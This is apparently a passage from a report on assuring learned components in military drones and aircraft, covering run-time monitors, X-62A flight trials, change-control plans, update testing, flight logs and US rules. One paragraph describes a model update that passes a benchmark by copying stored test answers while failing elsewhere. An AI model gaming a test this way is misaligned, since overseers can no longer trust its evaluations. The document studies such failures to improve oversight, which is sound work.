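A run-time monitor removes the need to prove anything about the network. The learned controller flies the aircraft, while a simple, conventionally written controller is on standby to carry out one safe manoeuvre. A switching rule checks many times a second whether that manoeuvre would still work, and switches to the simple controller just before it would be too late for the manoeuvre to succeed.

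Suppose the drone must stay above 30 metres until it starts its attack. If it is sinking at v metres per second, the safe controller takes τ seconds to respond and can then slow the descent by a metres per second every second, the drone will lose another

vτ + v²/(2a)

metres before it levels off. At 10 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a = 5, that is 2 + 10 = 12 metres, so the rule must hand over at 42 metres. An engineer can prove this for every speed the drone can reach. Because the proof doesn't mention the network, the company can retrain the network every week without repeating it.

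More elaborate monitors can also be simple enough to check completely. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a robot that patrols a nuclear store. Its monitor has three modes, which let the robot patrol, slow it when radiation passes one threshold, and stop it at a higher one. Software can explore every sequence of modes and readings that the monitor's design allows, which is not feasible for a large network.

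Fighter aircraft already carry a monitor of this sort, but it oversees a human pilot instead of a learned controller. Automatic ground-collision avoidance compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain and, if it predicts a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls up. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that flying into the ground is the leading cause of death in F-16s, partly because hard turns can make pilots lose consciousness.

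A monitor depends on accurate sensors and correct assumptions about the aircraft. A heavier warhead makes the drone slower to pull up than the monitor assumes, and a wrong height reading makes the rule useless. A monitor that can override can also cause an accident, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX.

### What the X-62A flew

The US Air Force has tested learned controllers on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. DefenseScoop (2024) reported 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's research agency, reported that the first flights had no major problems but differed in some ways from the simulations. By September 2023 the aircraft was flying mock dogfights against a crewed F-16.

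The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could switch the learned controller off but never had to during the dogfights, according to the Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The Washington Times (2024) noted that officials had not revealed whether the human or the machine won. An earlier AI pilot had beaten a human 5–0 in a simulator, but its developers had not yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe.

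Even 21 flights with no intervention would show only that the rate was below about 13 per cent per flight. The evidence on the pace of work is stronger, as the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the aircraft's safety trip system with allowing the team to fly an AI pilot, update it and fly again within hours, without airworthiness problems. Approval of the limits could stay in place while the software inside them changed, and a company retraining against new camouflage needs the same arrangement.

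Singletary and colleagues tested a more refined set of limits on the X-62A in September 2024. Their system, Guardrails, blends commands instead of switching abruptly:

command = (1 − λ) · pilot + λ · backup, where λ = e^(−β · max(0, h))

Here h is the remaining safety margin, which the computer finds by predicting what would happen if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, now. The parameter β sets how sharply the system intervenes. When the margin is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control; when no margin is left, λ is 1 and the backup manoeuvre takes over.

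A human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits in 14 tests over five flights. The aircraft stayed between the 18,700-foot floor and the 22,700-foot ceiling, and did not cross an invisible boundary on the map. It exceeded the g-force limit by fractions of a g. The system had limited the command, but the real control surfaces responded in a more complicated way than the mathematical model assumed. The model also ignored wind and treated the aircraft as a single point. The overshoots were harmless, but they show that a limit proved for a model may not hold exactly on the real aircraft.

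Some tests also produced rapid losses of speed, which no limit covered. The researchers suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack. Singletary runs a company that develops this technology. Nobody has yet reported the same trials with a learned controller flying the aircraft. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes similar limits placed around a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

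Testers can check run-time limits without waiting for a network to make an error. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a plan that includes flights in which a scripted controller replaces the network, to test the collision and boundary limits separately. An army could use the same method to fly its drone towards the altitude floor at every speed the drone can reach.

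Flights with learned controllers have since become more common. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 interceptions of airborne targets over eight flights, using an infrared sensor. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, with a human supervising. *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026) describes two X-62A programmes in which the aircraft followed AI commands within limits that users had set.

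### The British regulator's advice

Britain's Military Aviation Authority, which regulates military flying, recommends much the same design. Its notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment subject to MRP design*, issued on 10 October 2025, covers AI that affects an aircraft's flight path, engines or safety features. It advises early users to train models on large, high-quality sets of labelled data, keep them fixed after training, and use them within a defined operating domain. It also advises designers to reduce the learned component's criticality (the harm its failure could cause), for instance by adding conventionally built monitors that bound the whole system.

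According to the notice, the reason is that learned components lack the usual low-level requirements, and the Military Aviation Authority can't currently prescribe a solution "without architectural mitigation". The Authority also thinks such a component can't feasibly be tested in every foreseeable condition. For smaller drones outside full certification, it expects that models that adapt in use may need safety nets, manual overrides and "kill" switches.

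This guidance is good advice for a network that steers or manages an engine. It leaves the details to be agreed case by case, but a manufacturer can follow it with existing methods. It works only if a conventional monitor can detect the danger. For an altitude floor, the monitor needs a height sensor and some arithmetic, but detecting the danger is harder for the drone's recogniser.

### No simple monitor for a lawful target

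The drone has a learned component and a safe action, which is to climb away and break off. It lacks the third part it needs, a switching rule, because no sensor measures whether a target is lawful. That can depend on whether a truck carries shells or wounded people, whether a tank's crew is surrendering, and how many civilians are nearby. A second neural network could estimate whether a target is lawful, but it would need the same kind of evidence as the first, and camouflage netting that causes one to misclassify a target may well do the same to the other.

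A conventional monitor can check the narrower question of whether the drone is still following the vehicle the pilot chose. A vehicle travelling at 20 metres a second moves about 0.7 metres between pictures. If the point the drone is following jumps 5 metres, something has gone wrong and the drone should break off. This check is weaker when the drone loses sight of its target, because the drone tolerates a gap of one second. The vehicle could travel 20 metres in that time, so the monitor would have to allow a jump that large, even if the drone had switched to a van that emerged from the same trees. Cutting the gap to a quarter of a second reduces the allowed jump to 5 metres, but the drone will then abandon more good attacks, and an enemy who learns the rule can trigger it with a puff of smoke.

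Geographic limits can greatly reduce wrong strikes. The recogniser's error limit allows one wrong strike in 1,000 attacks, given how often civilian vehicles pass close to the target. If the commander excludes a road that accounts for nine-tenths of those encounters from the permitted area, the rate falls to one in 10,000. Cutting the recogniser's error rate tenfold would have the same effect but be much harder. However, the commander has to know where civilians are, and they move. The drone also needs an accurate position. If jamming forces it to navigate by camera, enforcing the boundary depends on another learned component.

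A time limit is the easiest limit to build because it needs only a clock. If the drone flies its last 20 seconds without the pilot's control, a van travelling at 15 metres a second could arrive from 300 metres away, where the pilot may never have looked. If the pilot keeps control until the drone is 300 metres from the target, 12 seconds remain, and the van could come from at most 180 metres away. That cuts the area from which a vehicle could arrive by almost two-thirds. This may just be possible against jammers with a reach of 200 to 300 metres, but it will not be possible against stronger ones.

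Of these measures, only human approval addresses lawfulness directly. The pilot may know that a village has been evacuated, or recognise a red cross under mud. But pilots judge from the same poor picture as the recogniser, and in the smoke example they missed more than half of the recogniser's wrong marks. Approval is also based on the scene at one moment, and nobody can withdraw it after the link fails.

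It is sensible for a person to decide what the drone may attack and for conventional monitors to enforce that decision, breaking off the attack if the tracked target's position jumps, the drone leaves the permitted area or time runs out. Engineers can specify each of these rules and prove that the software follows it. But none of the rules covers surrender, so if the tank's crew climbs out with raised hands eight seconds after the link fails, the drone will continue its attack.

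## Records and re-approval after a system is fielded

Retraining or replacing the recogniser's network doesn't affect the drone's altitude floor or time limit. But the September approval covers only version 9D in one operating domain, so it stops applying if the model changes or the conditions no longer match that domain. The conditions can change even if every file on board stays the same.

| Change | Evidence that no longer holds | Evidence that survives |
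|---|---|---|
| New weights, from retraining | Test scores, attack-team results and proofs about the network | Hazard log, operating domain, proofs about the run-time limits |
| New sensor, such as a cheaper camera | Test scores, and any limit that relied on the old camera's accuracy or timing | Training record and the model's hash |
| New theatre | The estimate that a civilian vehicle passes close in one attack in 20; overall scores as forecasts | Separate scores for conditions that both theatres share |
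| New enemy behaviour | Overall failure rates, because hard cases become more common | Separate scores for conditions the enemy hasn't changed |
| Learning in use | Test scores, from the first change of weights | Proofs about the run-time limits, if learning can't alter them |

Comparing hashes will reveal new weights, but someone has to monitor conditions in the field to notice a new theatre or decoy. Models that learn in use are the hardest to manage because every drone soon carries its own version. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) reports that the FAA wants extra oversight for such models, through run-time monitoring and continued safety evaluation. It also finds that practical guidance for after deployment is still vague or leaves the work to developers and operators.

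### How much to test again

The safest response to a change is full recertification, in which the army repeats the whole approval. That makes sense when the system moves to a new theatre or gets a thermal camera, but it is too slow to do every time a new decoy appears.

Regression testing, which repeats old tests to check that a change hasn't broken anything, takes less work than full retesting. With conventional software, testers can choose which tests to repeat. If a programmer changes how long the drone tolerates losing its vehicle, the trace data link that change to one requirement, one line of code and six tests. Retraining a model can shift every weight at once, and nobody can list the outputs it might affect. Replacing a model can also have large effects. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) cites an AI agent for statistical tests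 that made false discoveries in 8 per cent of the cases where there was nothing to find. After its developers swapped one language model for another, the rate rose to 78 per cent.

An army should rerun every picture test after every change, since a computer can do that in minutes. The army can decide how much slower testing to do, such as flights on a test range, based on the size and danger of the change.

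CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* proposes a faster route of this kind for Britain. Routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data from the same operating domain, would skip the full cycle, but a new type of network, a new domain or a change in risk would still require it. Contracts would state in advance what triggers a decision to retrain, such as falling performance or incident reports from operators, and name the official who makes it. JSP 936 already calls for monitoring and for continuing assurance whenever somebody modifies a model, but CSIS finds that contracts do not yet include concrete terms for this.

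The difficulty with the proposal is deciding what counts as routine. Nobody knows whether a night's retraining on local footage has changed the risk until somebody tests the result, even though such retraining would seem routine.

### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has a working system for approving changes in advance. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety. It can avoid this by submitting a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains the plan's three parts:

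1. The description of modifications lists a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks fixed beforehand.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together.

The current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends the same three elements.

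In one of FDA's invented examples, a company whose software examines photographs of skin lesions may add smartphones with cameras that meet the plan's minimum specification, but it needs a new authorisation to add a thermal camera that the plan doesn't mention. In another, a maker of ventilator software needs a new authorisation if it retrains the software as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard. The protocol should commit the maker to recording and withholding any version that fails for reasons the maker can't resolve. A maker that departs from its plan will generally be selling its device unlawfully.

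FDA also recommends comparing each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor. Otherwise, if each version may be 1 percentage point worse than the last, 20 updates can lower performance by 20 points without any of them breaking the rule. *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning‐based software as a medical device* studies this problem, which it calls "bio-creep".

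Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease from CT scans, has been through such an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports the maker's own comparison of the two versions on the same 300 patients. The plan allowed the new version to detect up to 10 percentage points fewer of the cases. The new version passed, detecting 3.6 points more, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.2 points fewer to 9.1 points more. Most groups within the 300 were too small to support separate claims. A 10-point margin would also be far too generous for a weapon that might hit an ambulance.

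These plans are still unusual. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 AI devices that FDA authorised in 2024 had one. Medicine also has advantages that an army lacks. Surgical tissue supported the diagnosis of 94.7 per cent of Fibresolve's test patients, while an army often can't establish what a burnt-out vehicle was. An enemy can also change how its vehicles look to defeat a sensor, a problem that doesn't arise with lung disease.

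Even so, an army could use the same structure. The drone's plan might allow retraining on new decoys filmed by camera type 1, in daylight over farmland. The plan couldn't list the decoys in advance, but it could set the tests and pass marks. Retraining for snow, another camera or an extra class of target would need a new approval. The plan should also specify who can order a return to the last approved version, and how quickly every drone can receive it.

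### A decoy fixed, ambulances lost

Suppose the company corrected the labels on the netted trucks and the army approved the result as version 10D. Pilots then report that the drone keeps marking inflatable tanks. That evening, the company adds 3,000 pictures of the decoys to the training data, labelled "no vehicle", and by morning it has version 11D. Many of the new pictures also show the pale, box-shaped army trucks that deliver the decoys, correctly labelled as military. Training on these pictures has made the network tend to call any pale, box-shaped vehicle a military truck.

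Independent testers run both versions on the same pictures:

| Test | Version 10D | Version 11D |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles recognised, out of 2,000 | 1,906 (95.3%) | 1,912 (95.6%) |
| Inflatable tanks marked as real, out of 100 | 70 | 8 |
| Civilian vehicles mistaken for military, out of 2,000 | 16 (0.8%) | 19 (0.95%) |
| Ambulances among those mistakes, out of 40 in the test | 1 | 9 |

Version 11D fixes the decoy problem and still meets both of the army's requirements. Comparing the civilian totals reveals no problem. The picture-by-picture comparison shows that the new version makes 10 mistakes the old one didn't and corrects 7. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time.

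The testers find the fault only if they compare the ambulances separately. The new version gets eight wrong that the old one got right, and corrects none. If the versions were equally good with ambulances, each changed answer would be as likely to be an improvement as a loss, so the chance of eight losses and no improvements would be

(1/2)⁸ = 1/256

This is McNemar's test, which Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also used. It can work with as few as 40 ambulances because it compares both versions on the same pictures, so it doesn't matter that some are harder than others.

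Somebody must decide beforehand which groups to count separately. The FDA asks makers which high-risk groups they need to evaluate, and how they will check that a gain in one area hasn't caused an unacceptable loss in another. An army's list might include ambulances, buses, tractors and vehicles with people standing beside them. With 30 such groups and a threshold of 1 in 256, testers would expect a false alarm in roughly one update in nine, which would take a few hours to check.

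### Fifty-two approvals a year

Some bad versions pass even a careful test, and the chance that at least one will pass grows with each version tested. The same is true when a company trains 20 versions for one test. If every weekly update is bad and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes in a year is 93 per cent. If only one update in ten is bad, the chance is still about 23 per cent.

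Reusing the same test images increases the risk. Sun and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a new version passes the benchmark by copying a sound method's answers on every stored test, but is wrong about everything else.

Their remedy, continual validation, freezes each proposed version, tests it on newly simulated data and makes the test stricter every time. Leaving aside a small reserve, the permitted chance of wrongly passing update number r is

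δᵣ = 6δ / (π²r²)

These chances add up to δ, however many updates follow. Sun and colleagues tested this check on two AI data analysts with a 5 per cent limit on false positives. The check kept both analysts' false positive rates below 5 per cent, whereas the rates reached 9.8 and 18.3 per cent without it. With the check, the analysts still detected real effects 82 and 96 per cent as often as analysts given the best choice of safe updates.

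The army might accept a 5 per cent risk of ever approving an update that makes the drone switch to a civilian vehicle in more than one encounter in 50. By this formula, the first update would need 173 encounters without a switch, and the fifty-second would need 565. The year's updates would need about 24,500 encounters in total. That many are possible with simulated video but not on a test range, so the guarantee would cover only simulated encounters.

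### Safety cases that update themselves

A new version also leaves parts of the safety case out of date. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite research which found that engineers still maintain safety cases largely by hand, which is expensive and error-prone. Their design links each claim to its evidence and assumptions. When an update or an alarm in the field affects a claim, the software reopens it and classes it as valid, invalid or uncertain, with an estimate of what new evidence would cost. After the drone's retraining, the software would reopen the claim about civilian vehicles but not the claim that the drone breaks off within 1.1 seconds of losing its vehicle.

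So far they have built only the part that works during design. A plug-in rewrites the argument when one verification tool's results change, but engineers have to link the other tool's results by hand. They demonstrated it on an illustrative robot patrol, not a working robot.

The wider field is at a similar stage. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, audit logs and related methods, and found many designs and prototypes but fewer evaluations in realistic operation. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, sets a goal of demonstrating incremental certification in 2027–2029. An army can automate its test runs now, but a person should still decide whether the revised safety case holds. Without that check, a program that rewrites the safety argument every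 night could produce flawed paperwork like the Nimrod's much faster.

### Noticing drift

Between updates, conditions at the front may come to differ from those in the tests. Engineers call this drift, and it can go unnoticed because nothing breaks. *Operationalizing Responsible AI* points out that a model's answers can get worse while readings such as processor load and memory use stay normal. *AEGIS* identifies a similar gap in medicine, where the FDA's adverse event database can't capture gradual degradation, which isn't a reportable event.

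A drone unit can easily monitor the pictures its drones take. If 2 per cent of the test pictures were as bright as snow and 30 per cent of this week's are, the drone has probably left its operating domain, whether or not its answers were right. Decoys are harder to detect this way, because a good inflatable tank looks like the real tanks in the training data. To detect them, somebody has to check what the drones hit, for example by flying a second drone over the target.

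### What the drone should log

Investigators need a record of each flight as well as the record of development.

| Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Model version and hash | Was this an approved version? |
| Pictures, or their hashes | What did the recogniser have to work with? |
| Output and confidence for each picture | When did its answer change, and how narrowly? |
| Pilot's mark, approval and abort orders | What did the pilot choose, and when? |
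| Overrides and monitor events | Did the drone reach a limit, and did it break off? |
| State of the radio link | Could anyone have intervened? |
| Clock corrections and errors | In what order did things happen? |

A drone should log its last reliable time correction and number its entries in sequence, because jammers can block or falsify satellite time. Suppose the pilot's station logs an abort order at 14:03:07 and the drone logs the loss of its link at 14:03:08. If both clocks are right, the drone may have received the order and failed to act on it. If the drone's clock is two seconds fast, the link had already failed when the order was sent.

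Storing the pictures is a smaller problem than recovering them. The 600 pictures from the final 20 seconds fill 60 megabytes at 100 kilobytes each, and their hashes fill about 19 kilobytes. But a hash can only be used to confirm a picture that somebody has kept. The pilot's video won't match hashes of the original pictures because compression alters it, and once the link fails there is no second copy.

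Airliners carry flight recorders that keep at least the last 25 hours of data in memory built to survive a crash. The recorder from Lion Air flight 610 showed investigators that MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. An attack drone destroys its memory when it works as intended, and an armoured recorder would take weight from its battery or warhead. It therefore has to transmit its log before impact. A short, slow message containing the model version, vehicle type, confidence and tracked position may get through jamming that stops live video, and another drone could relay it.

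The surviving logs will come mainly from drones that kept their link or broke off their attack. An error rate calculated from these logs would leave out many of the attacks in which nobody could intervene. The army could fill part of this gap by flying some drones without warheads against staged targets under jamming, then recovering them.

If a drone comes down intact, the enemy may read its logs. To prevent this, the drone can encrypt its entries with a public key while the matching private key stays at headquarters, so it can write entries but can't read them back. This protects the finished log but not the model, because the drone has to decrypt the model to run it.

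### What a log can explain

Suppose a drone running version 11D hits an ambulance after its link fails, and the last pictures survive. The investigator can run them through 11D again and, because its weights are fixed, expect the same answers. She can then run them through 10D to see whether the update introduced the mistake. If darkening the ambulance's pale bodywork in the pictures corrects the answer, she has a good idea of the cause, and she can use the development record to find the pictures of the delivery trucks. Unlike Patriot's engineers, though, she won't find a rule she can read.

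Without the pictures, she can establish much less. An entry such as "military truck, confidence 0.97" records the network's answer but not the reason for it, and networks can assign high confidence to wrong answers. The log shows where the pilot placed his mark, but not whether he noticed a red cross. If the model had been learning in use, she would need a copy of its weights from the moment of the attack, because a later version might give a different answer.

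### Weekly updates in wartime

Sofia and colleagues describe a mismatch between military equipment, which armies buy over decades, and the AI models it carries, which must change in days or hours. Their evidence from Ukraine supports a weaker claim, that rapid software changes can influence results on the battlefield within months. Other examples from the war range from the week Zvook spent recording for a new weapon to the three months before the American bomb kits were first fixed. None of these cases shows whether frequent, lightly tested updates do more good than harm.

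There is still a strong argument for updating, because a model's test results can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Once the enemy puts out inflatable tanks, version 10D's old scores no longer reflect its performance at the front. If 200 of every 1,000 apparent targets are inflatable and pilots follow the drone's marks, they will waste about 140 drones on inflatables with version 10D and about 16 with version 11D.

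If an ambulance passes close to the target in two of those 1,000 attacks, the expected number of misread ambulances rises from 0.05 to 0.45. A commander will notice within days that 124 drones were saved, but may not hear about a misread ambulance for months.

Time pressure is a good reason to postpone range flights, but not to skip the comparison that catches this fault. The comparison uses 4,100 pictures, and the drone's own computer, at 30 pictures a second, could run both versions in under five minutes. An army should require this comparison before every release. It could then let units use a version that passes while range flights continue, provided that the drone flies less of its final approach without the pilot's control and makes no attacks near hospitals or evacuation routes. The approval should state that nobody has yet tested the version in flight, and it should expire on a fixed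 date.

An army that has no independent test images, or can't return its drones to the previous version, isn't ready for weekly updates. It would do better to keep version 10D and warn its pilots about the inflatable tanks.

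## What American and British rules require and what programmes do

Comparing how versions 10D and 11D perform on ambulances takes a few minutes, but an auditor can call its omission a breach only if a binding rule requires the comparison. If it appears only in a guidebook, the programme office can skip it and still comply. American and British documents contain both binding rules and guidance, sometimes on the same page, so an auditor has to determine which instructions are binding before judging a programme against them.

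### What binds an American programme

Congress makes the strongest rules. Title 10 of the US Code requires operational testing of major weapons before full production, though a small attack drone would probably cost too little to count as a major weapon. Below these laws are the directives, instructions and manuals that the Secretary of Defense issues and can amend, which bind the department's staff. Its guidebooks are only advisory. A company has to follow the department's documents only where its contract requires it.

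| Document | Force in December 2026 | Effect on the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binds the department | Requires realistic testing and a human choice of target |
| Manual 5000.101 (2024) | Binds the department, for some kinds of AI | Requires a data plan and a test set hidden from the company |
| Test guidebooks (2025) | Advice | Programme may ignore them |
| Responsible-AI tenets (2021) | A memo that officials should follow | Encourage monitoring after delivery |
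| AI strategy (January 2026) | The secretary's priorities and orders to officials | Presses for faster delivery |

The Pentagon last reissued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, on 25 January 2023, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic tests against opponents who adapt, and for data sources that the relevant staff can audit. That comes close to requiring an auditable development record, but the directive doesn't list what the record should contain.

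Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The invented drone would not need this approval because it counts as semi-autonomous. The directive still bars such a drone from selecting and attacking a new target after losing its link. If the recogniser switches from a tank to a passing van, an investigator could call that selecting a new target, while the company could call it a tracking error. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and argues for updating the definitions. An update would help with this drone if it settled whether a recogniser's mistake counts as selecting a target.

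Congress has added reporting requirements. The defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the defence secretary to tell Congress about changes to the directive, and the 2025 act requires a yearly report on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys. Congress may add more requirements. The Senate committee reported its version of the 2027 bill in June, the House passed another in July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. Section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) covers standards for networked, autonomous weapons that defend against small drones.

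The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) dates from July, five months before the negotiated text. A programme manager who planned around the rules approved then should check which of them remain in that text. The committee's draft is not binding, and the remaining rules will have no force until the bill becomes law.

### What the test manual covers

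DoD Manual 5000.101 took effect on 9 December 2024. It applies across the department, including to secret programmes, however a programme buys its system. Every programme must have a plan for managing and validating its data, including the independent test set. Testers must also examine the model inside the complete system, with the people who use it, and consider whether shrinking the model for a smaller computer has changed it.

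Tests of the model as a standalone component are listed under a "may" heading, which makes them optional. The drone's testers could therefore skip testing the recogniser on its own, but they would still have to test it running on the drone. If they can do only one, the test on the drone is the better choice because the army will fly the whole drone. Skipping the standalone tests would still be a mistake, since a computer can run thousands of pictures through the recogniser in the time it takes to prepare one flight.

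The manual also tells testers to consider the department's five ethical principles for AI, which date from 2020. One of them, "traceable", calls for auditable methods, data sources and documentation. The principle comes from a memo, but the manual makes it part of an operational test, which gives an auditor a stronger basis than the memo alone for asking to see the record.

A programme can depart from the manual, but if it is on the test office's oversight list, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must review and approve the exception. An auditor should ask to see that approval, which is the American counterpart of a waiver in the drone's development record.

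The manual's largest gap is in the kinds of AI it covers. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types" until test procedures for them mature. A separate instruction still requires operational testing of the excluded systems, but their testers have no procedures written for the purpose.

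Some of these systems are already in development. The projects that GAO examined included agentic AI, meaning software that carries out a task through a series of steps it chooses itself, usually with a generative model. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) sets out testing assumptions that may not hold for such software, including that testers can specify its inputs, that it repeats its behaviour, and that its objective stays stable. The drone's frozen recogniser gives the same answer to the same picture, but a planning assistant may take different steps each time a staff officer asks the same question. Testers would therefore have to judge many possible sequences of steps as well as the answer.

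### A new strategy and a new name

The January 2026 strategy set new deadlines for developing AI and called for an "AI first" force. It also changed what the department means by responsible AI. Since 2021 the department had used the term for an approach that included oversight, verification and monitoring. According to GAO, the strategy says responsible AI should use models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. Removing those limits does not show that a model can tell an ambulance from an army truck.

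The strategy also requires the Pentagon's AI office to align existing AI guidance with it. The directive and the manual are still in effect, but an auditor should note the date of any guidance she relies on, because the office may revise it.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office was also renamed, becoming the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), which reproduces the department's announcement. A September executive order had required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new term changes no existing regulation, and the department says that existing programmes will continue.

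The redesign of the office's website is a bigger problem for an auditor, because the site now names only two officials. Spokespeople also declined to confirm who runs the Maven programme. An auditor has to know who accepted the risks of each system before she can ask what that person had read.

### Ten officials and ten projects

GAO's October 2026 report, GAO-27-107837, gives a rare outside view of what programmes do. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one selected AI project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten parts as the five armed services, three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. One official per project answered between June and August 2025, and GAO's project descriptions are current to March 2026.

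| What GAO asked about | Answers |
|---|---|
| Requirements that match the responsible-AI tenets | Four officials said there were none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven said yes; three didn't know |
| Risks of using the system in operations | Six had identified some; four had not |

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) also reports that all ten components had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet. Nine had set up or begun to set up oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities.

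The four projects without matching requirements had not necessarily broken a rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets were "a memo" and "not a department instruction", and that some of the projects were at an early stage (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The three officials who didn't know about monitoring are more worrying. Manual 5000.101 says testing must extend into operations, and it is hard to see how testers would know what to retest if nobody watched the outputs. The six projects with identified risks are probably in better shape than the other four, because any system used in war has risks, and somebody had at least looked for theirs.

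Ten projects are too few to measure how common these problems are, and GAO, which didn't choose them at random, warns against generalising. Even in a random sample from the 378 projects that the department had reported, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 12 and 74 per cent. The officials were also describing their own projects, so a "yes" on monitoring may mean only that they intended to do it.

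But the survey's one clear case is enough to show that an important part of the department can run an AI project without a single requirement that matches its own tenets. The survey also predates the January strategy, so the strategy can't have caused the gaps.

Two of the written answers directly concern development records. An Air Force respondent wrote that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. The drone's investigator would have met the same obstacle if the fault had been in the secret base model. A Marine Corps respondent wrote that the responsible-AI tools weren't available on classified systems, where a lot of combat footage has to stay.

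Few people are available to help. The department authorised ten posts in its responsible-AI division in 2023, but only three were filled as of February 2026. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished. The council meant to coordinate the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to write a charter for the council and deal with the staffing shortage, but had done neither by 22 October.

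### A software pathway with gaps for data

Programmes that mainly buy software must use the software acquisition pathway, which the Pentagon created in 2020 to get frequent releases to users. Lugo and Davis followed an imaginary AI programme through the planning phase and, for comparison, a conventional software programme. At each decision they asked whether the official documents gave explicit help, partial help or none. For the AI programme, guidance on training data and model tracing was weak or missing.

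The pathway consistently supported incremental delivery and general cyber security. Besides the gaps on data and tracing, it gave weak or no guidance on when to retrain a model and how to handle drift. Supplementary documents filled some gaps, but a programme office has to find them and work out how they apply.

The drone's office would have to write strategies for acquisition, testing, cyber security and product support. It could finish all four without deciding who may keep the 340,000 training pictures or how many missed decoys should trigger retraining. Lugo and Davis recommend creating a branch of the pathway for AI and changing the standard documents to include these questions. The proposal is modest and sensible, because an official under pressure is much more likely to answer a question on the form than one in a supplementary guide.

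The study covered documents as they stood in November 2025, so it doesn't show how offices behave in practice. A good office may already ask for everything on the list, but it may not pass on what it learns. In a separate review of AI purchases, defence officials told GAO that they weren't prepared to collect lessons learned because department policy didn't require it. Those lessons could include contract terms on data rights and testing, which staff on the next drone programme would want to copy. The department's budget for autonomy and AI reached $13.4 billion in fiscal year 2026, so there will be many such programmes.

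### Half as many people to check the tests

In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered the Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, to shrink from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 members of the armed forces and one senior executive. This office assessed the Excalibur shell.

The armed services' own test agencies carry out most tests, while DOT&E reviews their plans, examines the results and rules on exceptions. The cut therefore leaves the testers in place and removes about half of the people who check their work. If the number of systems stays the same, each reviewer has to cover about twice as many. The office can respond by reading less of each file, taking longer, or overseeing fewer systems.

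The cut doesn't prove that any bad system has passed review, but learned components need more review than conventional ones because they change often and testers can't read their rules. A reviewer with twice as many files is less likely to notice gaps in the data, such as a lack of photographs of lorries under nets.

### Britain's directive

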